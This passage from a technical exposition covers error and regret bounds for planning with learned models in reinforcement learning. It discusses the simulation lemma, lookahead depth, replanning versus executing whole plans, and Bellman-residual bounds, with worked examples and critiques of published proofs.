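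(P − P̂)V̂ = (P − P̂)V* + (P − P̂)(V̂ − V*).

The first term is at most L*ε_W. The second is at most δ times the span of V̂ − V*, which is at most 2e/(1 − γ) when e uses L*. The direct comparison then yields

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ [2e/(1 − γ)] × [1 + 2γδ/(1 − γ)].

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second bracket is 2.98, while the corresponding factor in the earlier bound is 100. The new bound is tighter whenever δ is below one half. In the example, δ is 1 because the model puts all the probability for b on the wrong state.

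The form with L̂ isn't always smaller than the form with L*. In the following table, all the states of the last process are one unit apart and γ is 0.9.

| Process | Regret | Two factors, with L* | One factor, with L̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's machine | 0 | 38.6 | 3.99 |
| Robot that always moves left | 1.8 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Agent that stays in x | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

In the last row, V̂ differs by 0.2 between x and h. The direct comparison therefore counts a possible one-step error of 0.19 for both the optimal policy and π̂, but only π̂ incurs it. The model's error along the optimal path is 0.01 per step.

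### The simulation lemma

The comparison of V̂ with V^π̂ works for any fixed policy. Write V̂^π for the value of a policy π in the model, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values have a span of at most 1/(1 − γ). Measuring the transition error by total variation then gives

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

This is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration. They wanted to know how accurately an agent can evaluate a policy after visiting each state and action a given number of times. Their version bounded the error in each transition probability separately, while later work bounded the total error over next states.

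Regret is at most twice the lemma's bound. The optimal policy π* cannot have a higher value in the model than π̂, so if π* is truly better, the model's value must be too low for π*, too high for π̂, or both. Regret is therefore at most the sum of these two errors. The lemma bounds each error, because each is the difference between one policy's values in the two processes. The transition part of the regret bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ)², the same as the total variation term in the previous section with R_max = 1.

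### A tight bound on the value of one policy

The classic lemma can be very loose when the horizon is long. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

In the paper's notation, the formula is 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)), where ε_R is the reward error and ε_T = 2δ is the L1 transition error.

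The improvement comes from tracking how much probability the two processes still share. Both start in the same state and follow π. Let m_t(s) be the smaller of their two probabilities of being in s after t steps, and let M_t be the sum of m_t(s) over all states. Then M₀ = 1.

The probability of reaching s' at the next step is, in both processes, at least the sum over s of m_t(s) × min{P^π(s' | s), P̂^π(s' | s)}. From any state, the true and predicted next-state distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability. Adding over s' therefore gives

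M_{t+1} ≥ (1 − δ)M_t, and so M_t ≥ (1 − δ)^t.

The printed proof has the largest overlap over states at this step where it needs the smallest, but the conclusion holds.

Now suppose that the true process has the higher value; the other case is symmetric. On the shared probability, the expected rewards at step t differ by at most M_tε_r. On the remaining probability, 1 − M_t, the true process earns at most 1 and the model earns at least 0. The difference at step t is therefore at most

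M_tε_r + 1 − M_t = 1 − (1 − ε_r)M_t ≤ 1 − (1 − ε_r)(1 − δ)^t.

Multiplying by γ^t and adding over all steps gives the theorem.

The classic proof in effect adds δ to the misplaced probability at every step, without limit. With δ = 0.01, the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200. In the new proof, the total is at most 63% after 100 steps and never exceeds 100%. The following table gives both bounds for ε_r = 0 and δ = 0.01.

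| γ | Largest possible value | Classic lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With exact rewards, the new bound equals γδ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]. It is close to the classic bound when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, but they diverge once the model misplaces a noticeable amount of probability within one horizon. Lobel and Parr show that the classic lemma is the linear approximation to their bound for small errors.

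Two states are enough to attain the new bound. In the true process, the agent stays in one state and earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − γ). In the model, that state has a reward of 1 − ε_r and a probability δ of moving the agent to a second state, where it earns nothing forever. The value in the model is then (1 − ε_r)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). The transition error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

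### From one policy's value back to regret

Lobel and Parr also double their single-policy bound to limit regret. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the resulting limit is 99.5, down from 198. The doubled bound is not necessarily tight, because one process would have to produce the worst error for two policies at once. With the same γ and δ = 0.02, the single-policy bound is 66.4 and the doubled bound is 132.9, but regret cannot exceed 100. With exact rewards, the doubled bound exceeds the largest possible value whenever γδ > 1 − γ.

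Just below that point, the agent can lose nearly as much as the doubled bound allows. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses once between two states, receives no immediate reward for the choice, and then stays in the chosen state. The first state earns 1 per step and the second earns 0.01. The learned model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving permanently from the first state to one that earns nothing, and a 1% chance per step of moving permanently from the second to one that earns 1 per step. Both states are worth 50.25 in the model, so the agent may choose the second. Their true values are 100 and 1, so the regret is 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98, compared with the bound of 99.5.

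Here the model underestimates the value of one policy and overestimates the value of the other. If only one estimate were wrong, the agent would still rank the two places correctly.

### Problems that end after a fixed number of steps

Similar bounds hold without discounting when an episode lasts H steps. *Dual-Frontier*, a 2026 paper on when an agent can trust a learned model, bounds the error in a policy's predicted return by

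Hε_r + ½H(H − 1)R_max δ.

Each reward error counts once, so the reward term grows linearly with the episode length H. A transition error can affect every later reward, so an error at the first step can change H − 1 rewards, an error at the second step H − 2, and an error at the last step none. These numbers add up to ½H(H − 1), so the transition term grows quadratically with H.

With ε_r = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward term is 1 for 100 steps and 2 for 200. The transition term rises from 49.5 to 199, close to the maximum possible return of 200. Lobel and Parr improve this formula too by counting shared probability. When the rewards are exact, their bounds are 36.6 for 100 steps and 113.4 for 200.

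*Dual-Frontier* bounds regret by the sum of the value error of the chosen policy, the largest value error over all policies, and any shortfall in planning. Both value errors are necessary because an agent can predict the return of its chosen policy perfectly and still have high regret if it undervalues a better policy that it never tries. The paper takes the largest error over all policies because the agent does not know which one is optimal.

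Watching the agent act may not reveal such an error, since the model can be exact for every state and action that π̂ visits. *Dual-Frontier* proves a limit on how well behaviour can identify the causes of a loss. Suppose an agent's return falls short by c, partly because its planning method is limited and partly because its model is wrong. Different processes can produce exactly the same record of behaviour but divide c differently between the two causes. Any method of estimating the split from that record has a worst-case average error of at least c/2. Testing actions the agent has not taken can supply the missing information.

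The same two errors can be used to test whether to switch from the current policy to a new one. The switch is certain to help if the predicted gain exceeds the sum of the model's largest possible errors for the two policies. *Dual-Frontier* tried a test based on this principle in small artificial worlds with 16 states, four actions and episodes of 4 to 12 steps. Over 11,520 proposed changes, the test reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. A change that fails the test may still be an improvement, so the paper recommends gathering more evidence about it instead of treating the model as wrong.

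### Accurate values with a bad policy

A small value error does not guarantee a good policy, even though the value error can be much larger than the regret. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári give a counterexample in which the model's optimal values are arbitrarily close to V* and the regret is arbitrarily large. They use factored linear models, in which the transitions are a product of two simpler operators so that planning can take place over a small set of summary values. The transition weights in these models need not be probabilities, and in the counterexample they are 0 and −1. Adding one state produces the same effect with ordinary probabilities.

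Let γ = 0.9. From the starting state, action a₁ gives reward 0 and leads to a state where the reward is 1 forever, which has value 10. Action a₂ gives reward 9 and leads to a state where the reward is −1 forever, which has value −10. The model's rewards are exact, and so are its transitions from every other state, but it predicts that both actions lead from the starting state to a state with value 0.

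| | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 9 |
| True value of the next state | 10 | −10 |
| Predicted value of the next state | 0 | 0 |
| Q* | 9 | 0 |
| q̂ | 0 | 9 |

The starting state is worth 9 in both the true process and the model, so V̂ equals V* in every state and ε_V = 0. But in the model the action worth 9 is the wrong one, a₂, so the agent takes it and its regret is 9. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises the regret to 900 and leaves the value error at zero.

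Singh and Yee's theorem, which gives zero regret when ε_V = 0, does not apply here because it assumes the agent looks one step ahead with the true rewards and transitions. An agent that used them with this V̂ would choose a₁. The combined bound applies, and its transition term reflects the error of 10 in the expected value of the next state.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári list several papers, including the original work on kernel-based reinforcement learning, that bound the error in a model's optimal values instead of the regret of its policy. An agent that plans and acts with the same model needs a bound on the error in its action values or on regret itself. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári recommend bounding regret directly, because a bound on the action-value error already contains one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and converting it into a regret bound adds another.

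## Planning several steps ahead before using the value function

Many planning agents simulate H steps in their model, use V̂ to estimate the value of the state where the simulation ends, and take the first action of the best plan. H is the lookahead depth. Setting H = 1 gives the greedy policy of the earlier sections, which relies on V̂ for everything after the next transition. At the other extreme, an agent that plans fully in its model doesn't need a separately learned V̂.

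### Lookahead as greedy action on a better value function

In state s, the agent looks for the plan with the highest value of

E[ r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r̂(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H V̂(s_H) ], starting from s₀ = s,

where the states follow the learned model. We can solve this problem backwards. Let V₀ = V̂, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the results of repeated Bellman backups in the model. V₁ is the value of the best single step followed by V̂, V₂ is the value of the best two steps followed by V̂, and V_{H−1} covers all the steps after the first. The first action of the best plan therefore maximises

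r̂(s, a) + γ E[V_{H−1}(s')], with s' drawn from P̂(· | s, a).

This is the one-step greedy rule with V_{H−1} in place of V̂. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) bases its proofs on this equivalence. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) makes the same observation about model predictive control (MPC), the engineering term for planning repeatedly over a limited horizon.

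One backup of V̂ in the learned model gives 5.428 for a good machine and 4.350 for a worn one, which are the highest q̂ values for each state in the first table. With H = 2, the owner uses these values in place of 5.2 and 4.5. Replacing a worn machine is now worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.428 = 4.385, and keeping it is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 4.350 = 4.215. The owner therefore replaces it, and the regret falls from 2.31 to zero.

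The equivalence requires plans in which later actions can depend on the states reached. Many planners search for a fixed sequence of actions, which is as good when transitions are deterministic but can be worse when they are random. Suppose the owner knows the true process and V*, and plans two steps ahead from a good machine. The best fixed sequence is to keep the machine twice, which is worth 5.241, while a plan that replaces it only if it wears out is worth 5.345.

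### A bound for agents that replan at every step

If the agent takes the first action of its plan, observes the next state and plans again, it follows a single policy that is greedy on V_{H−1}. The combined bound therefore applies, with the error of V_{H−1} in place of ε_V.

To find that error, compare a model backup of V_k with a true backup of V*, which returns V*. Using V_k instead of V* changes the result by at most γ times the largest error in V_k. Using the model instead of the true process changes the backup of V* by at most e = ε_r + γL*ε_W. Therefore

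error of V_{k+1} ≤ γ × (error of V_k) + e.

After H − 1 backups, the error is at most γ^(H−1)ε_V + e(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−2)). Choosing the action takes one more model step, so the action-value error is at most γ^H ε_V + e(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), and

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] × [γ^H ε_V + e(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)].

At H = 1 this is the combined bound. As H grows it approaches 2e/(1 − γ)², the bound with L* for full planning.

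The second bracket equals e/(1 − γ) + γ^H × [ε_V − e/(1 − γ)]. Planning deeper therefore lowers the bound exactly when ε_V, the error in the agent's existing value function, exceeds e/(1 − γ), the upper bound on the error in the value function that full planning in the model would produce.

For γ = 0.95 and e = 0.02, the threshold is 0.4. The table gives the bound for a value function well above the threshold and one below it.

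| Depth H | Bound for ε_V = 2 | Bound for ε_V = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 54.3 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 16 |

Discounting reduces the value error slowly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20, but with ε_V = 2 the bound does not fall below 20 until H = 55.

A higher bound does not imply higher regret. For the machine, e is 0.193 and the threshold is 1.93, far above the ε_V of 0.19. Moving from H = 1 to H = 2 raises the bound from 7.28 to 10.4, even though it eliminates the regret.

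The rule can also recommend a depth with a worse guarantee than full planning. Suppose the transitions are exact, ε_r = 0.02 and ε_V = 0.2. The rule then recommends H = 1, where the agent can lose up to 8.4. Full planning loses at most 2 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.8, by the direct comparison of value functions in the previous section. Its regret can reach the 16 in the last row only when reward and transition errors act together, as they did for the agent that stayed in x.

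According to the rule, the best depth is always either one step or as many as possible. An intermediate depth can be best if the model gets worse as a plan moves away from familiar states. Let e_k be the largest one-step model error in states that a plan can reach after k model steps. Going from depth H to H + 1 then changes the bracket by

γ^H × [e_H − (1 − γ)ε_V].

Planning one more step lowers the bound if the model error at that step is below (1 − γ)ε_V. With γ = 0.95 and ε_V = 2, this limit is 0.1. If the model error is 0.02 at the first step and grows by 0.01 per step, it reaches the limit at the ninth step, and planning further makes the bound worse.

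### Replanning against carrying out the whole plan

An agent could instead carry out all H steps of its plan before planning again. Suppose its model is exact. The plan has the highest total when V̂ scores the final state. Scoring with V* instead changes the total for this plan by at most γ^H ε_V, and likewise for the optimal policy, so one plan loses at most 2γ^H ε_V. The next plan starts H steps later, when discounting has reduced its losses by a factor of γ^H. Adding up the losses gives

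2γ^H ε_V/(1 − γ^H) for an agent that completes each plan.

A replanning agent can make a mistake of the same size at every step, so its bound is the general one with e = 0:

2γ^H ε_V/(1 − γ) for an agent that replans at every step.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), by Kendall Lowrey and co-workers, introduced POLO, which combines model predictive control (MPC) with a learned value function. The paper defines a policy that takes only the first action of each plan and then replans, but it states the smaller bound for this policy. The proof assumes that the agent's first H actions together form an optimal H-step plan. When the agent replans after every action, each action comes from a different plan, and together they may form a very poor one.

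For example, suppose an agent in state x has two actions. Action b costs c and keeps the agent in x. The other action is free and moves it to y₁, from which it passes through y₂, y₃ and so on to y_H, where it stays. It has no choices or costs after leaving x. Since it can leave x immediately for free, V* is zero everywhere. Let V̂ be +1 at y_{H−1} and −1 in every other state, so ε_V = 1.

With γ = 0.9 and H = 5, if the agent leaves at once, it reaches y₅ after five steps, and the plan is worth −0.9⁵ = −0.590. If it first chooses b and then leaves, it reaches only y₄, and the plan is worth −c + 0.590. The second plan looks better whenever c is below 1.181, so the agent chooses b, planning to leave on the next step. But it is still in x when it replans, so it chooses b again and never leaves. With c just under 1.181, it loses about 11.8, close to the first-action bound of 11.81. The formula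 in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives a maximum loss of only 2.88.

Over its first five steps, this agent incurs c five times and ends in x, for a total of −5.43 using V̂ to value the final state. The optimal policy's total is −0.59, so the agent doesn't meet the proof's requirement that its total be at least as high. An agent that completed its plan would choose b once, leave, and lose only 1.18.

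We can also see the problem after four backups, when the value function is too high by 0.656 in x and too low by 0.656 in y₁. This is the trap with states x and y from the section on action-value errors, with 0.656 in place of ε_V.

The smaller formula is correct for agents that complete their plans, and some processes attain it. Suppose the agent in x can either move to a state with V̂ = −1 and stay there, with zero reward throughout, or take a five-step trip back to x, where V̂ = +1. The trip's first step has a reward just above −1.181, and the other steps have zero reward. If all true optimal values are again zero, the agent takes the trip every time. It loses just under 1.181 at the start of each trip, so its regret is just under 1.181/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.88.

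Replacing γ with γ^H in Singh and Yee's theorem also gives the smaller formula. Efroni and colleagues warn against assuming that this substitution works. Although H backups shrink errors by a factor of γ^H, not all results for one-step methods carry over. For example, their own bound on the number of iterations of a multi-step algorithm still contains 1/(1 − γ).

The correct and published bounds differ greatly at realistic settings. The humanoid experiments in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* used γ = 0.99 and H = 64. With these values, the correct bound for replanning is 105ε_V and the published one is 2.2ε_V. The bound for one-step greedy action is 198ε_V, so planning 64 steps ahead reduces the bound by about half, rather than by the 99% that the published result implies.

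In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) extended the formula to learned models. Their method, LOOP, replans at every step, but they state in the appendix that their proof excludes replanning for simplicity. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the LOOP formula to a policy that they define as replanning at every step, a case the LOOP proof excludes.

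### Model error in the published bounds

The LOOP theorem measures model error by total variation. With rewards between 0 and R_max, V̂ between 0 and V_max, and exact knowledge of the rewards, its bound is

[2/(1 − γ^H)] × [C + ζ/2 + γ^H ε_V],

where ζ is the planner's shortfall and

C = δ × [R_max × (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γ^(H−1)) + Hγ^H V_max].

As in the classic simulation lemma, the theorem's bound on the misplaced probability grows by δ at every step, so the reward at step t can be wrong by up to tδR_max and the final value by up to HδV_max.

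Sikchi and colleagues interpret the theorem as a trade-off, in which more depth reduces the effect of value error but increases that of model error. This depends on V_max. If it takes its usual limit of R_max/(1 − γ), the sum simplifies to C = γδR_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)², and the model's contribution to the bound is

2γδR_max/(1 − γ)²

at every depth. The formula then always favours deeper plans. Model error increases with depth only if V_max is smaller, because a short plan then relies on a function that limits how much a misplaced transition can cost. The trade-off in their discussion comes partly from comparing lookahead in a learned model with one-step greedy action under exact transitions.

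Bhardwaj and colleagues have an H-step theorem as well, with the same α for cost and transition errors as in their one-step bound. The regret is at most twice the sum of four terms:

- γ(1 − γ^(H−1))/[(1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)] × αH(c_max − c_min)/2, for the effect of wrong transitions on costs within the plan;
- γ^H αH/(1 − γ^H) × (V_max − V_min)/2, for their effect on the final value;
- α/(1 − γ), for wrong costs;
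- γ^H ε_V/(1 − γ^H), for the value error.

The first term is looser than the corresponding term in LOOP because it counts H steps of misplaced probability at every step of the plan, even the second, which the model reaches after only one transition. The term therefore grows without limit as H increases. With γ = 0.99, costs between 0 and 1, values between 0 and 100 and δ = 0.001 (α = 0.002), the transition terms contribute 19.8 to the bound at H = 1, 26.7 at H = 64 and 99.7 at H = 500. In LOOP they contribute 19.8 at every H.

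This proof also follows one plan for H steps, although the algorithm replans after each action. To adapt the LOOP bound to replanning, we can treat C + γ^H ε_V as the action-value error, which gives

[2C + ζ + 2γ^H ε_V]/(1 − γ).

This bound is (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) times the published one, or 47 times at γ = 0.99 and H = 64. It is valid but can be very loose for deep plans, where the direct comparison of value functions bounds the effect of model error more tightly.

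### How prediction errors grow along a plan

Replanning has the larger bound when the model is exact, but it lets the agent correct for a model that is wrong. Suppose the model's one-step Wasserstein error is ε_W and the transitions have Lipschitz constant K. At each step of a fixed sequence of actions, the existing prediction error grows by a factor of at most K and the model adds a new error of at most ε_W. After k steps the prediction is off by at most

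ε_W × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(k−1)).

If K = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2ε_W. If K = 1, it can grow in proportion to k, and if K = 2, it can reach (2^k − 1)ε_W.

The earlier example s' = 2s + a has K = 2. Suppose the true process also adds 0.01 at every step and the model omits this. An agent that follows a fixed six-step plan ends up 0.63 away from the state the model predicted. If it instead observes the state after every step, it can correct each error of 0.01 before it doubles.

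The depth bound has no factor of K because it compares optimal values rather than positions. Since L* is at most 3 in this example, as we found earlier, each model step at γ = 0.9 adds at most 0.9 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.027 to the value error before discounting, however far apart two trajectories would drift under a fixed sequence of actions.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies prediction errors in models whose states are networks, with nodes that may represent agents, tools or tasks. When the connections are fixed, the paper's error bound has the same form as the sum above, with K equal to the product of a factor for the network's structure and a factor for the model's weights. The paper's regret bound grows faster than linearly with the planning horizon if γ times the growth factor exceeds 1.

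In one experiment, six kinds of model were trained on seven types of 50-node network, and their squared prediction error was measured after 1 to 48 steps. The median error did not always rise with the number of steps.

| Model | 1 step | 8 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.130 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Message-passing network | 0.0018 | 0.00020 | 0.00027 |
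| Song and Cai's method | 0.0017 | 0.00020 | 0.00033 |

Of these four, only the graph convolutional network had a higher error after 48 steps than after one. The errors of the other three, and of the two models not listed, fell at first and then rose slightly. The theoretical growth factor predicted the final error poorly. It averaged 225 per step for networks in which every node is connected to every other, yet these networks had the lowest median error after 32 steps. The factor did correlate with how quickly errors grew between steps 4 and 32.

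Song and Cai also report that planning regret was much higher at a horizon of 32 than at one step for every type of network. A 32-step task has more reward to lose, so this comparison alone does not separate the effect of accumulated prediction errors from that of task length. Their clearest result is that, for networks whose connections change, training on changing connections reduced the 32-step prediction error by a factor of 11 compared with training on fixed ones, and it helped in all 36 paired comparisons.

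### What the planning experiments found

In the experiments in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, the planner had an exact simulator, so only the value function could be wrong. A simulated humanoid learned to stand up from the floor after 12,000 time steps, or 96 seconds of experience. Planning with the learned value function beat planning to the same depth without it. In another test, the planner ignored all rewards along the way and maximised only V̂ after 64 steps. The humanoid still got up consistently, whereas acting greedily on the same V̂ gave poor results. When V̂ was made less accurate by changing the size of the humanoid's head, longer plans could offset some of the damage. The benefit of longer plans is consistent with the theory, but the bound only halves between acting greedily and planning 64 steps ahead, so it does not account for such a large difference in behaviour.

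Sikchi and colleagues tested LOOP with learned models. They took value functions that two algorithms, CRR and PLAS, had learned from fixed datasets of simulated locomotion, and added planning when the agent acted. This raised scores by an average of 15.9% over CRR and 29.5% over PLAS. The gains varied widely. On one type of dataset, planning raised CRR's score by 30.6% for a hopping robot and by 1.0% for a running one. In separate experiments where the agent collected its own data, a planner with the same horizon as LOOP but no value function performed poorly.

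Bhardwaj and colleagues tested planning with deliberately wrong models. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, using a model in which both had half their true mass. Their method takes a weighted average of the estimates from every depth up to H = 64 rather than choosing one depth. A parameter λ sets the weights, which are (1 − λ)λ^i for each depth i below H and λ^H for the full depth. With λ = 0 the agent uses only its learned action values, and with λ = 1 it uses only the 64-step plan.

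Over a wide range of λ, the agent did better than planners without a value function, whether they used the same wrong model or the true one. Performance was poor at λ = 0.95 (an average depth of about 18 steps) and at λ = 1, and it began to fall when λ dropped below 0.6 (about 1.5 steps). The best setting was therefore intermediate, which a bound with a constant e cannot explain. One possible reason is that model errors grew along the plan, as in the version with e_k. But λ also affected how the agent learned its value function, and long plans were harder to optimise. Even with the true model, a planner without a value function did better with 32 steps than with 64.

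Reducing λ during training led to faster learning. The agent relied on the model while its value function was still poor, then shifted towards the value function as that function improved. This agrees with the depth rule, since ε_V falls with experience while a fixed model's error stays the same. In a harder task, reorienting a pen with a robot hand, the method's success rate was at least 30% higher than a planner's with the same errors in mass, inertia and friction. The method could not match a planner with the true model when its own model doubled these quantities.

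More recently, Lin and colleagues found that planning can make the value function worse. TD-MPC2, a widely used method, learns a value function for a fast policy but collects data with a planner, which often behaves differently from that policy. They compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the fast policy's average returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high by 15% for a simple hopping task and by 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls. The planner may avoid the states that V̂ overestimates, so the agent never collects the data that would correct those estimates.

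An extra term in the training objective keeps the fast policy close to the planner's choices. On a set of humanoid locomotion tasks, adding this term more than doubled the average return at the end of training. On seven other, generally less complex tasks, the average improvement was small. The depth bound takes ε_V as given, so it does not capture this effect of planning on the data.

### What current planners do

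According to Bertsekas, the most common MPC design takes the first action of a plan and discards the rest. TD-MPC2 also works this way. At each step it samples many action sequences, simulates them in its model, adds V̂ at the end, shifts its search towards the best sequences and takes one action. Bertsekas notes that the game-playing program AlphaZero has a very similar structure, with a deep search followed by a learned evaluation of positions. The bound with 1/(1 − γ) is the relevant one for such planners.

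*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) applies the design to motorway driving. It argues that a short horizon is enough if the learned value function is reasonable, because the remaining error falls sharply with each extra step. The worst-case bound improves more slowly. With an exact model and γ = 0.95, ten steps of lookahead still leave 63% of the one-step bound. MPC often uses no discounting, which makes the bound infinite. Engineers can instead use results that depend on the structure of the problem, such as the fast convergence of Newton's method near a solution, which both papers relate to lookahead.

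Other planners follow part of each plan. *A Theoretical Framework for Parallel Lifelong MAPF Using Group Decentralized Planning* (2026) analyses RHCR, a method for routing many agents without collisions, which follows each plan for a fixed number of steps and then replans. The argument for complete plans extends to this case. If an agent with an exact model follows the first m steps of each H-step plan, each plan still loses at most 2γ^H ε_V, and the next one starts m steps later. Its regret is therefore at most

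2γ^H ε_V/(1 − γ^m).

At γ = 0.99 and H = 64, this is 105ε_V for m = 1, 13.6ε_V for m = 8 and 2.2ε_V for m = 64. In the chain example, following two steps of each plan is enough to get the agent out of x.

With a learned model, the agent has to weigh this advantage against the prediction errors that build up while it follows an old plan. For neural-network models, *AdaReP* (2026) proves regret bounds for replanning after a fixed number of steps and for replanning when a measured error passes a threshold. It measures regret against a clairvoyant optimal trajectory. The bound for replanning after a fixed number of steps adds up the effects of model error over all the steps since the last plan, and it holds only if the errors are small enough to keep the agent close to that trajectory.

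## Estimating the errors and computing a bound from data

Since an agent can't compute ε_V without knowing V*, Singh and Yee bound it using the Bellman residual. An agent with a learned model can make the same replacement, and can then compute or estimate every input to the bound. The remaining difficulty is that the bounds so far require the largest errors, while data mostly provide average errors.

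### Replacing the value error with the Bellman residual

Suppose first that the agent knows the rewards and transitions exactly. Let b(s) be the change that one Bellman backup makes to V̂(s):

b(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V̂(s')] } − V̂(s).

The Bellman residual η is the largest absolute value of b(s) over all states, and it is zero only if V̂ = V*. For the machine with V̂(good) = 5.2 and V̂(worn) = 4.5, a backup gives 5.365 and 4.25. The changes are +0.165 and −0.25, so η = 0.25.

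Singh and Yee use an inequality from Porteus, ε_V ≤ η/(1 − γ). It holds because the backup of V̂ is within γε_V of V*, and V̂ is within η of its backup, so ε_V ≤ γε_V + η. Substituting Porteus's inequality into their theorem gives a regret bound of 2γη/(1 − γ)², which the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* also state. For the machine, this bound is 45, although no policy can lose more than 10.3.

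As with a value function computed by planning, a direct comparison avoids the extra horizon factor. The greedy action attains the maximum in the backup, so V̂(s) + b(s) equals its reward plus γ E[V̂(s')]. Subtracting this from the Bellman equation for V^π̂ gives

V^π̂(s) − V̂(s) = b(s) + γ E[V^π̂(s') − V̂(s')],

which expands into the discounted sum of b along the path of π̂. An optimal action need not attain the maximum, so for V* the same steps give an inequality: V*(s) − V̂(s) is at most the discounted sum of b along the path of an optimal policy. Subtracting one result from the other gives

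V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ (sum of γ^t b(s_t) under an optimal policy) − (the same sum under π̂).

Both paths start in s, so the terms b(s₀) cancel. Each remaining sum is at most γη/(1 − γ) in size, and therefore

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γη/(1 − γ).

This argument follows a proof in Munos (2007), *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. Munos takes absolute values before cancelling the shared term, which gives the slightly larger bound 2η/(1 − γ). For the machine, the bound with the cancellation is 4.5 and the regret is 2.31.

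Bounding regret through ε_V instead of directly from η can loosen the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, let γ = 0.9 and consider two states, x and y, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Let V̂ be +1 in x and −1 in y. A backup changes these values by only 0.1, so η can be 0.1 even though ε_V = 1. An agent that chooses once between the two states will give up as much as 1.8 in reward to reach x, which equals 2γη/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee's bound for ε_V = 1 is 18, because it covers the case where the agent loses 1.8 at each of its 10 effective steps. For that to happen, the agent would have to return to the state where it makes the choice, and V̂ would have to be +1 there while its backup was −0.9. The residual would then be 1.9 instead of 0.1.

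Even when ε_V is known, using η instead gives a bound less than twice as large as Singh and Yee's. V̂ is within ε_V of V* and its backup is within γε_V of V*, so η is at most (1 + γ)ε_V. In the last example, the residual bound is ten times smaller than Singh and Yee's.

### A bound for a learned model

An agent with a learned model can compute backups only in that model. Let b̂(s) be the change that one such backup makes to V̂(s), and let η̂ be its largest size. An agent that plans exactly in its model has η̂ = 0, and the earlier comparison for that case needs only one new term:

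V̂(s) − V^π̂(s) = −b̂(s) + (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γ E[V̂(s') − V^π̂(s')].

The reward and transition terms together are at most e = ε_r + γL̂ε_W. Each step therefore adds at most η̂ + e, and the whole difference is at most (η̂ + e)/(1 − γ). The same limit applies to V*(s) − V̂(s), so

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2(η̂ + e)/(1 − γ).

The terms b̂(s₀) cancel again, so γη̂ could replace η̂.

As an example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, so no policy's regret can exceed 20. Let η̂ = 0.05, ε_r = 0.02, L̂ = 3 and ε_W = 0.01.

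| Source of error | Size per step | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Residual in the model, η̂ | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Rewards, ε_r | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Transitions, γL̂ε_W | 0.0285 | 1.14 |
| Total | 0.0985 | 3.94 |

The agent therefore loses at most 3.94 out of a possible 20. If we instead used the same inputs to bound ε_V, we would get ε_V ≤ 0.0985/0.05 = 1.97, and the combined bound would be 40 × (0.0485 + 0.95 × 1.97) = 76.8. This bound is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum possible loss.

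The table also shows what the agent should improve. Further planning reduces η̂, since each backup in the model multiplies it by γ or less. After 32 backups, η̂ is below 0.01, and if L̂ is still 3, the bound is about 2.3. Planning cannot bring the bound below 1.94, the share that comes from e, and the agent needs a better model to reduce that share.

Running the policy can also tighten the bound, because the average return of π̂ directly estimates V^π̂. Suppose V̂ = 15 in the starting state and the agent earns 14.5 on average. Then V* is at most 15 + 1.97 = 16.97, so the regret is at most about 2.47. The upper bound on V* still depends on the model's errors for actions that π̂ never takes.

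### Estimating the inputs

The agent can compute η̂ from its own model. With a few thousand states, it can check the residual at every state, but with continuous states it has to search for the largest residual. If the search misses the state where it occurs, the agent underestimates η̂.

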